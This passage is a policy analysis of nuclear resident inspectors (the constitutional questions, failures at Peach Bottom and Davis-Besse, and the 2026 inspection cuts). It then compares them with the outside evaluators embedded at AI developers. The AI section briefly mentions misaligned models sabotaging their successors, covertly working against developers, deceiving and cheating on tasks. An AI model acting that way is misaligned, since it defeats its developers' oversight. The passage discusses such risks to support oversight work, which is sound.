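Nuclear power's absence from the list is not strong evidence that the exception excludes it, because the list covers only industries on which the Supreme Court has ruled, and the Court has not ruled on NRC inspections. The majority left hotels out because nothing inherent in running one poses a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare" comparable to the risks of the four industries, but running a reactor does pose such a risk. The majority also worried that most of the rules on hotels resembled those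 on many other businesses, so an exception that covered hotels could extend to so many businesses that little of the warrant requirement would remain. The NRC's reactor regulations apply to very few companies and would not fit any other kind of company. Lower courts do not treat the list as closed, and since 2015 they have continued to recognize additional industries, including California's massage businesses.

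The NRC could still inspect plants if a court held that nuclear power is not a closely regulated industry. Under Patel, the government has to provide for review only when a business objects. The NRC could subpoena records, and a company could contest the subpoena before a court ordered it to comply. To enter the premises, the NRC could ask a judge for a warrant based on neutral criteria from its baseline inspection program. But an uncooperative company could then delay an inspector at the gate, which the "immediate unfettered access" requirement is meant to prevent.

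The NRC's penalties are also slower than an arrest at a hotel desk. As Meanor describes the procedure at the time, a company received written notice and could respond, ask for a hearing and appeal within the agency. The judge held that it was then entitled to a new trial in federal court if the government sued to collect. An independent judge could therefore decide whether the company had been right to refuse. But the company had to refuse first, and each day of refusal could count as another violation, whereas the hotel owners won a chance for review before risking a penalty.

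### Why the office looks like a taking

General Atomics compared the free office to quartering troops. The Third Amendment forbids the government to house soldiers in a private home in peacetime without the owner's consent. The comparison is legally weak, since the inspectors are not soldiers and a nuclear plant is not a home. But the comparison does reflect something unusual about the rule, which made the company accommodate the government's staff, while most regulation restricts what a company does with its property.

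The law firm Conner, Moore & Corber cited a 1935 decision, *Louisville Joint Stock Land Bank v. Radford*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that took away some of a bank's rights in mortgaged farmland. Davis did not explain why the NRC's lawyers still considered the office requirement constitutional. The notice drafted for publication stated that the requirement was neither an arbitrary use of the NRC's power nor an unreasonable burden.

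In 1979 a test of reasonableness may have seemed sufficient. The Supreme Court had decided *Penn Central v. New York City* three days after the comment period closed, weighing a regulation's economic effect, the owner's expectations and the character of the government's action. The NRC would probably win under that test, because a 250-square-foot room would be a very small expense for a nuclear plant.

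Three years after the NRC issued its rule, the Court decided *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982). New York required landlords to let cable television companies install equipment on their buildings, usually for a one-time payment of $1. The cable and boxes took up very little of Jean Loretto's roof. The Court held that a permanent physical occupation is a taking no matter how small it is or how much the public benefits. The cost to the owner affects only how much compensation is due.

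The inspectors' office is much like the cable equipment. The NRC occupies the room for as long as it wants, and the company cannot use it in the meantime. In one respect the office is a clearer case of a taking, because the government itself is the occupant. The company still owns the room and would get it back if the NRC withdrew its residents. But Loretto would also have regained her roof if she had stopped renting out apartments, and the Court did not accept that as a reason to deny her compensation.

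### Access as a condition of a license

The NRC's best answer comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), even though the property owners won that case. A California regulation let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the regulation was a taking of the growers' right to keep people out, even though each visit was temporary.

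California warned that the same reasoning would threaten ordinary government inspections. Chief Justice John Roberts answered with several exceptions, and two of them help the NRC. The first covers reasonable searches. Landowners traditionally had no right to exclude an official conducting such a search, so a search that complies with the Fourth Amendment and state law takes nothing from them. If the NRC is right about warrants, its inspectors' entry is not a taking either.

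The other exception covers conditions on benefits such as permits and licenses. The government may require access in return for a license if the condition has an "essential nexus" with the effects of the licensed activity and "rough proportionality" to them. The condition must address a problem that the activity creates and must not demand much more than the problem justifies. Roberts expected reasonable health and safety inspections to pass this test easily and cited four statutes as examples. The last is Section 161(o) of the Atomic Energy Act, 42 U.S.C. 2201(o), which he described as "nuclear material inspections".

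A more direct endorsement would be hard to find, but this one has limits. The case was not about the NRC, so the example is not a binding ruling. The example also covers only access for reasonable health and safety inspections, which leaves out antitrust. And the Court wrote only that inspection regimes will "generally" not be takings. Lewis & Clark Law School notes that Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, worried about inspections ranging from food products to preschools.

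The exception also applies only where there is a license. California's farm labor board had pointed out to the Court that some inspection programs exist without one, The New Republic reports. A government that inspects an unlicensed business has to rely on the exception for reasonable searches, or on some other ground. Davis's argument about advance consent, which added little to the answer on warrants, is most useful on takings because a company's acceptance of a license is central there.

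### Does that reasoning cover a room as well as a visit?

| Case | Who occupies or enters | For how long | Does the owner lose the use of a space? | Condition of a license? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Loretto* | A cable company's equipment | Indefinitely | Yes | No |
| *Cedar Point* | Union organizers | Up to 3 hours a day, 120 days a year | No | No |
| NRC inspection | Residents and other inspectors | Each visit | No | Yes |
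| NRC office | Residents, a secretary and visiting staff | As long as the NRC wants it | Yes | Yes |

No Supreme Court decision covers the combination in the last row. In *Cedar Point*, Roberts wrote about owners who give up a right of access, but exclusive use of an office goes beyond access. The exception for reasonable searches does not cover the office either, because writing reports at a desk is not a search.

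However, the test for license conditions is broad enough to apply. It comes from two disputes over building permits, *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987) and *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994). In *Nollan* the state wanted a permanent public path across a family's beachfront land, and in *Dolan* a city wanted a strip of a store owner's property. The government lost both cases because it had not shown that the condition fit the problem, not because it had asked for something permanent.

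The NRC can show that the office requirement fits the need behind it. An operating reactor creates the need for inspection, a resident inspector needs a room close to the work, and the rule requires little more than that. The NRC's 1979 decision to abandon the fixed minimum size helps its case, because *Dolan* requires an individual judgment about each property. The NRC requests an office at a particular site and then approves the space there.

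A condition can be valid even if the government could have paid for what it requires. A city that may refuse a permit because a building would cause flooding may instead require the builder to give up land for drainage, without buying it, if the requirement is proportionate. So a company's objection that the NRC could rent the room and have just as good an inspection program would not by itself make the rule unconstitutional.

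*Loretto* raises a more serious difficulty. New York argued that landlords could avoid the cable equipment by not renting out their buildings, and the Court replied that the state could not make the right to rent depend on giving up compensation. A utility might say the same about running its reactor. But renting out a building is an ordinary use of property, and the Supreme Court has distinguished such "basic and familiar uses" from special benefits that the government grants. Running a power reactor has never been an ordinary use, because private companies have always needed a federal license to do it.

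Companies whose plants were already licensed in 1979 had the strongest claim, because the NRC added the office-space condition after they had spent their money, whereas a company that applies today knows about it beforehand. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court allowed the government to make pesticide companies give up trade secrets in return for registering their products, but only where the companies had submitted the data without a promise of confidentiality. Reactor licensees likewise had no promise that they would never have to house an inspector, and they had notice from Section 187 that the rules could change.

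The office requirement is therefore probably constitutional, though this is less certain than for the right of entry. If a court disagreed, the usual remedy would be compensation, because the Fifth Amendment allows the government to take property for public use if it pays. The cost would be small, and in 1977 the NRC's staff had planned for the government to pay it. The resident program could easily survive a ruling that the government must pay rent, but a ruling that inspectors need warrants would do more damage because compensation could not make up for the loss of surprise visits.

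### What makes the rule defensible

The license does the most to protect the reactor rule from constitutional challenge. Operating a reactor is inherently dangerous, companies had no earlier right to do it, and the government publishes the inspection duties before a company applies for a license. Without the license, the government would lose its clearest answer to the takings objection, and a court would look harder at whether the industry was closely regulated. This matters for any industry, including AI, that the government might want to inspect before licensing it.

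The constitutional question also depends on how the NRC uses its power. It stations resident inspectors at every operating plant, so no official chooses which companies to watch. Inspectors may examine only what relates to the license. If a company refuses them entry, the government has to impose a penalty or go to court, where a judge can consider the company's objections. The office is small, and the inspector needs one on the site.

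A legislature writing such a rule from scratch could make it even safer from constitutional challenge. It could set a minimum frequency of inspection in the statute, limit warrantless entry to safety purposes, and let a company ask for quick review of a demand for old records, as long as the company preserved them. It could also have the government pay rent for the office, which would cost very little and remove the Fifth Amendment objection.

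## What have resident inspectors caught and missed?

By 1981 every operating nuclear power plant in the United States had a resident inspector, so no plants without one remained for comparison. The evidence on how well residents do their job comes from a few early evaluations, failures at plants that had residents, and the NRC's counts of what its inspectors have found.

### A slow start, then a rush

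The NRC began with 20 reactor sites, according to GAO. It wanted 22 residents in place by the end of September 1978, including two at fuel factories, but only eight had arrived by then. In *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program*, Greher, Thompson and Slider (1980) blamed the shortfall on the difficulty of moving people at short notice. The NRC had 18 residents on site by December and 40 at the end of September 1979. It missed its 1979 goal of 49 partly because the accident at Three Mile Island that March had drawn staff away.

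The accident also made the program much bigger. In July 1979 the Commissioners approved at least two residents for most operating sites, and the number of residents planned for September 1980 rose from about 75 to 157. In a March 1980 letter to the Senate, the NRC (1980) reported that it had residents at 53 reactor sites, 40 of them operating or preparing to start up. Lochbaum dates full coverage of the operating plants to 1981.

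To move this fast, the NRC drew its senior residents mainly from the regional offices, which lost many of their most experienced inspectors. Many of the second residents were new to the NRC and trained at the plant they were inspecting. GAO found that residents bound for one common type of reactor got seven days on a control-room simulator, while a reactor operator normally got two to three months. The simulator reproduced a Westinghouse plant, even for inspectors going to reactors designed by another company.

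GAO also thought the NRC should have sent residents to the worst plants first. Regional officials kept informal records of which plants performed badly, but they had quotas to fill and sometimes sent inspectors where the inspectors were willing to live.

### What the early evaluations could show

GAO based its 1979 review on existing studies and on interviews with officials at NRC headquarters, three regional offices, one utility and two plants, and with industry and consumer groups. It criticized the NRC for filling residents' days with fixed procedures even though they had unrestricted access to the plants. One resident feared that significant problems would go unnoticed because the procedures left no time to look for them.

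GAO also found that NRC officials disagreed about what residents should do when they saw a problem. If a safety valve was open during an accident and should have been closed, some officials thought the resident should only observe, while others thought the resident should at least tell the company.

The NRC's report to Congress was more favorable, though Greher and colleagues cautioned that it was not a full evaluation. Greher worked in the NRC's inspection office, and co-authors Thompson and Slider worked for Teknekron Research, a consultancy the agency had hired. They calculated that residents spent 53.4% of their working time on inspection between October 1978 and June 1979, compared with about 25% for regional inspectors, and concluded that inspection time had roughly doubled.

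That comparison slightly overstates the increase, because the figure for residents includes time spent following up particular events and the figure for regional inspectors does not. With the equivalent work included, the regional inspectors' share in the same report is 28.8%, so the increase was about 85%. The figures also do not separate time spent watching work from time spent reading records, although more direct observation was the main reason for having residents.

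Teknekron also interviewed 62 employees of six utilities. A majority thought that plant staff were more careful with a resident around, but only about half of that majority thought the extra care made the plant safer. A few worried that attention to written detail could make the plant less safe by discouraging people from thinking for themselves. The utilities had some reason both to be polite about their regulator and to play down the need for it, so these opinions are weak evidence either way.

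The utilities agreed more readily that residents were convenient. A resident who knew the plant could find documents without help, walk around without an escort and take a question straight to the right person. Utilities found it easier to explain a technical problem to someone on site than to a distant office by phone.

By the time of GAO's *Better Inspection Management Would Improve Oversight of Operating Nuclear Plants* (1985), the NRC had resident inspectors at every plant. Many of the inspectors and utility officials GAO surveyed believed inspection had improved since Three Mile Island, and most believed it ensured safe operation. But about 40% of the inspectors said they lacked the time to make sure plants complied with the regulations. The average inspection time per plant had fallen in 1983, even as the NRC added requirements.

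In 1985, GAO also criticized the NRC for not using the industry's reports of problems at operating plants to decide what its inspectors should look for, a criticism that later proved important. An inspector at one plant could therefore miss a warning sign that engineers elsewhere had already learned to recognize.

### Do residents lose their objectivity?

Congress had asked for the 1980 report partly because a House committee feared that residents would grow too familiar with the companies they inspected. The NRC had strict rules to prevent this. It would not send an inspector to a utility that had recently employed him, and it limited postings to between three and five years. Residents could not share a car to work with plant employees, ride the company's bus or attend its social events. The rules on social events also covered their families, which was hard in a small town where the utility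 was the main employer.

Greher and colleagues reported no clear evidence that any resident had lost objectivity. Supervisors telephoned their residents almost every working day and listened for signs of lost objectivity, such as the phrase "my licensee", but this method would catch only the more obvious cases. The NRC had also created a special team whose duties included checking inspectors' objectivity. GAO found that by late 1979 the team had evaluated management at only five reactor sites, none of which had a resident.

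One resident reported 14 violations in a year and another only two. An NRC official suggested that low counts might mean residents were becoming lenient, while another thought residents might be passing violations they found to regional inspectors to report. Companies might also have been breaking fewer rules because someone was watching. GAO could not tell which explanation was right, because the NRC had never worked out how many violations to expect.

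The NRC placed most confidence in assigning a second resident. Other federal agencies with resident inspectors had consistently recommended giving them a colleague on site, and two residents can question each other's judgment in a way that a weekly visitor cannot. But Greher and colleagues admitted that the second resident was often a junior newcomer and so not really a peer. A new inspector may hesitate to tell a senior colleague that he has become too close to the plant manager.

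Moving inspectors regularly is a cruder way to protect their objectivity. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors* (1983) accepted that moving gave inspectors wider experience, which helped their objectivity, but found that a resident needed one to two years to get to know a plant fully. Under the NRC's five-year limit, a resident would spend 20% to 40% of each posting still learning the plant.

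Inspectors also lost money when they moved. Greher and colleagues put the average loss at $5,000, and one inspector reported losing $14,000. GAO feared that experienced residents would resign rather than move again, and recommended that the NRC find another way to protect objectivity. By then the NRC had concluded that inspectors had generally not lost their objectivity, but GAO noted that the agency had only limited means of measuring this.

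The limit has since doubled to ten years, which increases residents' expertise by reducing the learning period to between 10% and 20% of a full posting. Whether the longer limit has made residents more lenient is unknown, for the same reason that GAO could not answer the question in 1979. The two best-known failures at plants with residents had mostly other causes.

### Asleep at Peach Bottom

On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping in the control room. The agency had learned of it from a tip a week earlier. In its order, the NRC said that control-room staff had slept or otherwise neglected their duties from time to time for at least five months, particularly on the shift from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. Shift managers either knew and tolerated it or should have known. The NRC later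 fined the company $1.25 million and fined individual operators. The plant did not restart until 1989.

Peach Bottom's resident inspectors had been entitled to immediate entry since 1979 and could have walked into the control room on any of those nights. But residents mostly worked days, and the NRC relied on occasional visits to cover other hours. Even today's minimum of 50 hours a year outside normal working hours would cover only about 21 of the roughly 2,800 such hours in five months. Inspectors could easily miss people who slept only some of the time.

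The case weakens two earlier arguments. In 1977 the NRC's staff decided against round-the-clock inspection partly because they thought little of significance happened outside the main shift. In 1979 GAO argued that unannounced inspections mattered less once a plant had a resident, since staff could not prepare for someone who was always there. This reasoning did not apply at night, when the resident was usually absent.

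An inspector who came at night might also have found everyone awake. GAO had noted in 1979 that getting into a plant could take as long as 30 minutes, which gave managers plenty of warning. The NRC approved work on the no-warning rule in August 1987, less than five months after the shutdown, which suggests it had Peach Bottom in mind. The rule makes night visits more revealing, but it has no effect on nights without one.

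A tip revealed a problem that five months of access had not uncovered. This is a reason to have an inspector whom employees know and can approach, although the tipster could have phoned a regional office instead.

### Do companies break the access rules?

There is little public evidence of how often companies delay inspectors or warn their staff. The clearest enforcement case under 10 CFR 50.70 is still the dispute at Callaway, where the NRC threatened a utility's construction permits because its contractor would not show investigators its records. That dispute began in 1978, before the rule required immediate entry or banned warnings. The dispute over escorts at Point Beach concerned the newer entry provision, paragraph (b)(3), but it led to a legal interpretation rather than an enforcement action.

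A short delay at the gate or a guard's careless remark would breach paragraph (b)(3) or (b)(4), but would normally count as a minor or low-level violation. The NRC can note such a violation in a routine inspection report without imposing a fine, and it does not appear to publish totals for each paragraph of the rule. A small number of known cases could mean that companies comply, or that inspectors rarely discover warnings, since a guard who successfully telephones ahead leaves little for them to see.

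### The hole at Davis-Besse

Resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had evidence of a much more dangerous problem but did not recognize it. In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor found that acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the vessel that holds the nuclear fuel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the hot, high-pressure water inside. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and the plant would have needed its emergency systems to keep the fuel from melting.

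The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Water had been leaking for years through a crack in one of the nozzles that pass through the lid, leaving the acid behind. The NRC had already warned plants in 1988 that leaking boric acid could corrode steel parts.

GAO reviewed the case in 2004 and found that the residents knew boric acid had built up on the lid and kept clogging air filters. But they did not know that these signs could point to serious damage, so they did not fully report them to other NRC staff, some of whom might have understood. The NRC had also rated the company a good performer, based largely on the company's own information, which made close attention seem less necessary.

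A stronger right of entry would have made little difference, because the residents already had access and some of the evidence. They lacked the training to interpret that evidence and a reliable way to get it to a specialist. GAO had pointed out this weakness in 1985, when it found that the NRC was not using experience from other plants to direct its inspections.

Headquarters also made mistakes. In 2001, after engineers found cracked nozzles at other reactors, NRC staff drafted an order requiring Davis-Besse to shut down for inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the cost to the company had strongly influenced this decision. The company's owner, FirstEnergy, later admitted that employees had given the NRC false information about earlier inspections of the lid, and agreed in 2006 to pay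 $28 million to avoid prosecution.

The false statements show why it matters that inspectors can check the equipment as well as the paperwork. They do not fully excuse the NRC, because its own staff had seen deposits inconsistent with the company's reassurances.

Getting help from specialists remained a problem. In 2014 the inspector general surveyed residents, and Lochbaum summarized the results. Only 52% felt they got timely, high-quality technical support on regulatory questions, and 20% could not easily work out whom to ask at headquarters. The survey also found that 19% thought the NRC did not properly consider people's expertise when it assigned them to a site. Lochbaum, who once taught at the NRC's training center, recalled a student with 30 years' experience with one type of reactor whom the agency was retraining for another.

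### What have they caught?

It is harder to find a serious accident that a resident prevented, partly because prevented accidents leave less of a record. An inspector who notices a closed valve and tells the shift manager may have prevented an accident, or someone else might have found the valve an hour later. The examples that Greher and colleagues gave Congress in 1980 were all of quick responses. In one, a reactor shut down late at night, and the resident went back to the plant and confirmed that nothing serious was wrong. In another, a resident checked a spill from a truck and assured the local authorities that it was not radioactive. Both residents gave the NRC useful information sooner, but neither discovered a fault that the company had missed.

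The best statistical evidence comes from *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), in which the NRC's senior staff official proposed changes to the agency's main inspection program. The NRC grades findings by color, from Green for very low safety significance through White and Yellow to Red. In ten years, inspectors made 972 findings when checking how well companies identify and correct their own problems, more than under any other procedure, and twelve of them were White.

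The large team that visited each plant every two years to examine this subject found none of the 12 faults. King said this was because residents and individual regional inspectors were more likely to find significant problems in their daily work and when following up particular issues. This supports the case for regular presence, but the figures do not separate residents from regional inspectors or show how many of the 12 faults the companies would soon have found themselves.

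An NRC employee similarly told CNN, without giving examples, that inspectors had found things the plants had not, including "significant safety findings" (Nilsen, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*).

One well-documented catch concerned flood protection at Fort Calhoun, a plant beside the Missouri River in Nebraska. NRC inspectors concluded that the plant's plan, which relied partly on sandbags stacked on top of its floodgates, would not protect vital equipment from the highest flood the plant was supposed to withstand. The company disputed this, but the NRC issued a Yellow finding in October 2010 and the company improved its defenses. In June 2011, the river flooded and surrounded the plant.

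The inspectors at Fort Calhoun found the fault before the flood. But the fault was in a written plan and the height of a barrier, so an inspector who came once a year could also have found it. The case is therefore good evidence for independent inspection but weaker evidence for resident inspectors in particular. Residents are better placed to see things that change from day to day, and faults of that kind are less likely to become well known if someone corrects them the same day.

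### The cut of March 2026

On March 25, 2026, the Commissioners approved the biggest change to reactor inspection since the present system began in 2000. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records the decision, which cuts baseline inspection hours by an estimated 38% but keeps at least two residents at every operating plant. The 38% also includes savings made in 2025 and changes to security inspections, according to NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. A typical two-reactor site had been receiving 2,012 hours a year, so a 38% cut would leave roughly 1,250.

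The NRC was partly following instructions. The 2024 ADVANCE Act required it to identify improvements to its inspection programs, and Executive Order 14300 directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens. King also argued that plants had become safer while inspection had hardly shrunk.

| Measure | Change reported by King |
|---|---|
| Events that could have led to a serious accident | Yearly number down about 60% over 25 years |
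| Sudden reactor shutdowns | Yearly average since 2020 about half that of the first five years |
| Inspection findings worse than Green | Yearly average since 2015 about 70% lower than in 2000–2014 |
| Plant performance indicators worse than Green | Yearly average in 2015–2024 86% lower than in 2000–2014 |
| Baseline inspection hours per site | Down about 7% since 2000 |

The first two measures are the most persuasive because they count events at the plants and do not depend on how hard inspectors look. The number of operating reactors fell during the period, but King reported essentially the same results per reactor. The trend in findings is weaker evidence because the NRC changed how it judged some security findings, and inspectors may find less if they look less.

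None of these measures shows how much inspection a safe plant needs. Some of the improvement may have happened because inspectors were there, and King acknowledged that the data could not establish an exact relationship between inspection hours and performance. Davis-Besse is a reason for caution, since the NRC gave the plant less attention partly because it seemed to be performing well. The comparison is limited because King relied on trends across all plants and the NRC can still add inspections at a plant that gets worse.

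Some of King's proposals affect inspections related to earlier failures. One would reduce the hours spent checking for boric acid corrosion, which caused the hole at Davis-Besse, but leave that inspection otherwise much the same. Another would drop the separate procedure for flood protection and have inspectors cover the subject when they checked equipment and preparations for bad weather. Under a third, residents would no longer have to complete a set number of control-room observations each quarter, because they were already watching operators there during other work. Each change is reasonable if inspectors still do the work under another heading, but in a busy week they can more easily skip an optional check than a required one.

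King wanted to abolish the team that had produced none of the 12 White findings. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, the Commissioners kept the team but halved it to two people and had it visit every three years. King had also proposed a smaller engineering inspection every year, but the Commissioners went further and approved one every three years.

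### What happens to the residents' time

King's plan left the number of resident inspectors unchanged but reduced their own baseline inspections by a net 232 hours a year at each site, although NRC officials told CNN that the cuts would not affect inspectors on site. Residents would spend 40 to 80 of those hours helping with engineering inspections and about 60 on subjects such as emergency planning and security. The NRC would use the rest to cover for absent colleagues, respond to events and carry out extra inspections.

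Having residents do more of the work that specialists used to do could make good use of people who know the plant well. But the problem at Davis-Besse was that residents saw something they didn't understand and a specialist might have. The Commissioners also told the staff to prepare regional inspectors to work on licensing, so residents may have fewer specialists to call on.

The two resident inspector posts at each plant are not always both filled. According to NRC figures, seven resident offices fell below 90% staffed in 2025, though this was an improvement on previous years.

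The NRC also raised the threshold for recording a problem as a finding. Companies must still correct every violation, but fewer faults of very low significance will appear in inspection reports. King wanted clearer criteria because inspectors had applied the old ones inconsistently, and the number of Green findings had varied widely between regions. At least one NRC staff member formally disagreed with the change, and the agency has not published the objection. The number of findings will probably fall even if plants do not improve, so it will be a poor measure of whether the cut was safe.

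### The critics' reply

Critics had objected before the vote. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chairman, pointed to the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, where regulators had let the power company inspect itself and overlook safety problems. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that President Trump's executive orders had broken the NRC's independence. The NRC employee who spoke to CNN did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident, but thought inspectors would miss things and more staff would leave.

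Fukushima is an imperfect comparison, because each American plant will still have two federal inspectors and more than a thousand hours of inspection a year. The concern about independence is more serious, because an agency under orders to reduce burdens has a reason to read its data favorably, even if the data are sound. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, did not think a reduction was wrong in itself, but he wanted the NRC to check afterward whether it had done the right thing. The Commissioners did order a review of the new engineering inspections after two years.

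The NRC's defenders replied that the largest cuts fell where inspectors found the fewest problems. Before the vote, CNN reported proposed reductions of 56% in emergency preparedness and 48% in security, compared with 30% in reactor safety. Jeremy Groom, then running the NRC's reactor office, said that companies had mature programs in the first two areas. But those programs matter most in rare events, so many quiet years are weaker evidence that they would work. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) criticized a related decision to phase out mock attacks led by the NRC, which will instead watch exercises that the companies run.

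### Reactors without residents

The promise of two residents covers only today's large reactors. In a footnote, King wrote that the NRC was still working out how to oversee the next generation, including "if resident inspectors are needed". Morgan Lewis took this to mean that they may not be. Whether they are needed may depend on the design. A small reactor that runs with few staff and little maintenance would give a full-time inspector less to watch, but a new design also has less operating experience.

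The NRC's staff will have more freedom to decide such matters. Morgan Lewis reports that the Commissioners no longer expect to vote on most changes to reactor oversight. The staff will usually just inform them of a change, sometimes in notes that the public does not see.

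## What access do outsiders have to AI developers now, and would residents add to it?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each agreed to let assessors from private organizations work inside the company. These assessors have no government authority and can enter, inspect and publish only as far as their agreement with the company allows.

Until recently, outsiders often saw a model only shortly before its public release. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model (one with goals its developer did not intend) could sabotage its successor in that time. The risk also depends on the company's controls, such as whether it monitors every copy of the model in use, and nobody can judge those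 controls by testing the finished product.

A pilot early in 2026 went further: the nonprofit evaluator METR assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and published its findings in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read its raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. The companies had to approve what METR disclosed, but METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, they had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

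In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so even if the others did not. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on September 12.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a METR team had started work. The company said it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It would instead show the evidence to evaluators, who would publish their reasoning and conclusions. Two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

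EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have Anthropic equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Their access is similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, which is a clearer standard than the one in 10 CFR 50.70, based on "regular plant employees." Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on risk.

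Anthropic does not pay METR for this work. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. Its money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

METR publishes its own reports, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, and it decides what falls within them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

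METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major report after the announcement, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

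For that report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, much more than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. The assessment may have begun under different terms. Readers still had to trust METR's judgment on a question where METR itself said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. At a nuclear plant, the NRC, not the company, decides what to remove from an inspection report to protect trade secrets.

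No law requires Anthropic to keep METR in the building. Before the terms came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic would be able to revoke any authority METR had. A contract could give METR some protection, such as a notice period. But unlike a resident inspector, an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to avoid a serious quarrel with the developer.

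### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organizations and assigned each a subject.

| Assessor | Subject | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, including unreleased ones, at various stages of training; training data; test results; records of flagged behavior |
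| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts of its attempts, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only; their raw chains of thought; selected tests and transcripts |
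| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internal workings of models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access conditions in the most detail. OpenAI must approve each participating Transluce staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. They work on site for six weeks from early December, using devices that OpenAI supplies. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts computing resources and workspace but no other compensation.

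Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because Apollo Research thinks some of the worst risks arise before release. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's managers will see them. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

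Apollo Research is embedding a team of six at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms, under which OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

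The rule on conversations protects OpenAI from having an offhand remark published as fact. But it weakens one of the main reasons for working inside a company. If an engineer says a manager ignored a warning, that engineer may be the only source, and OpenAI would have to confirm the story before the public heard it.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay is reasonable if the report describes a flaw that attackers could use before the company fixes it, but less so if the report would only embarrass the company before a product launch.

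These agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the program much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. The two agreements with published terms also expire automatically. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

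### What the law gives officials

The European Union's AI Act gives officials the strongest powers now in force. Articles 91 and 92 let the European Commission demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. They also let it evaluate the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026. The powers are meant for particular inquiries, and neither article lets officials enter a company's offices or have continuing access to its systems.

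Article 75 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, may allow the Commission's AI Office to visit developers. If the same company makes a model and an AI system based on it, such as a chatbot, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority, a body that checks whether products comply with EU law. Under a 2019 EU regulation, those powers include unannounced inspections and entry to business premises, so the AI Office could claim a right of entry to check the system. But Article 75 does not provide for a permanent presence, and the AI Office would have trouble using it at an office in San Francisco.

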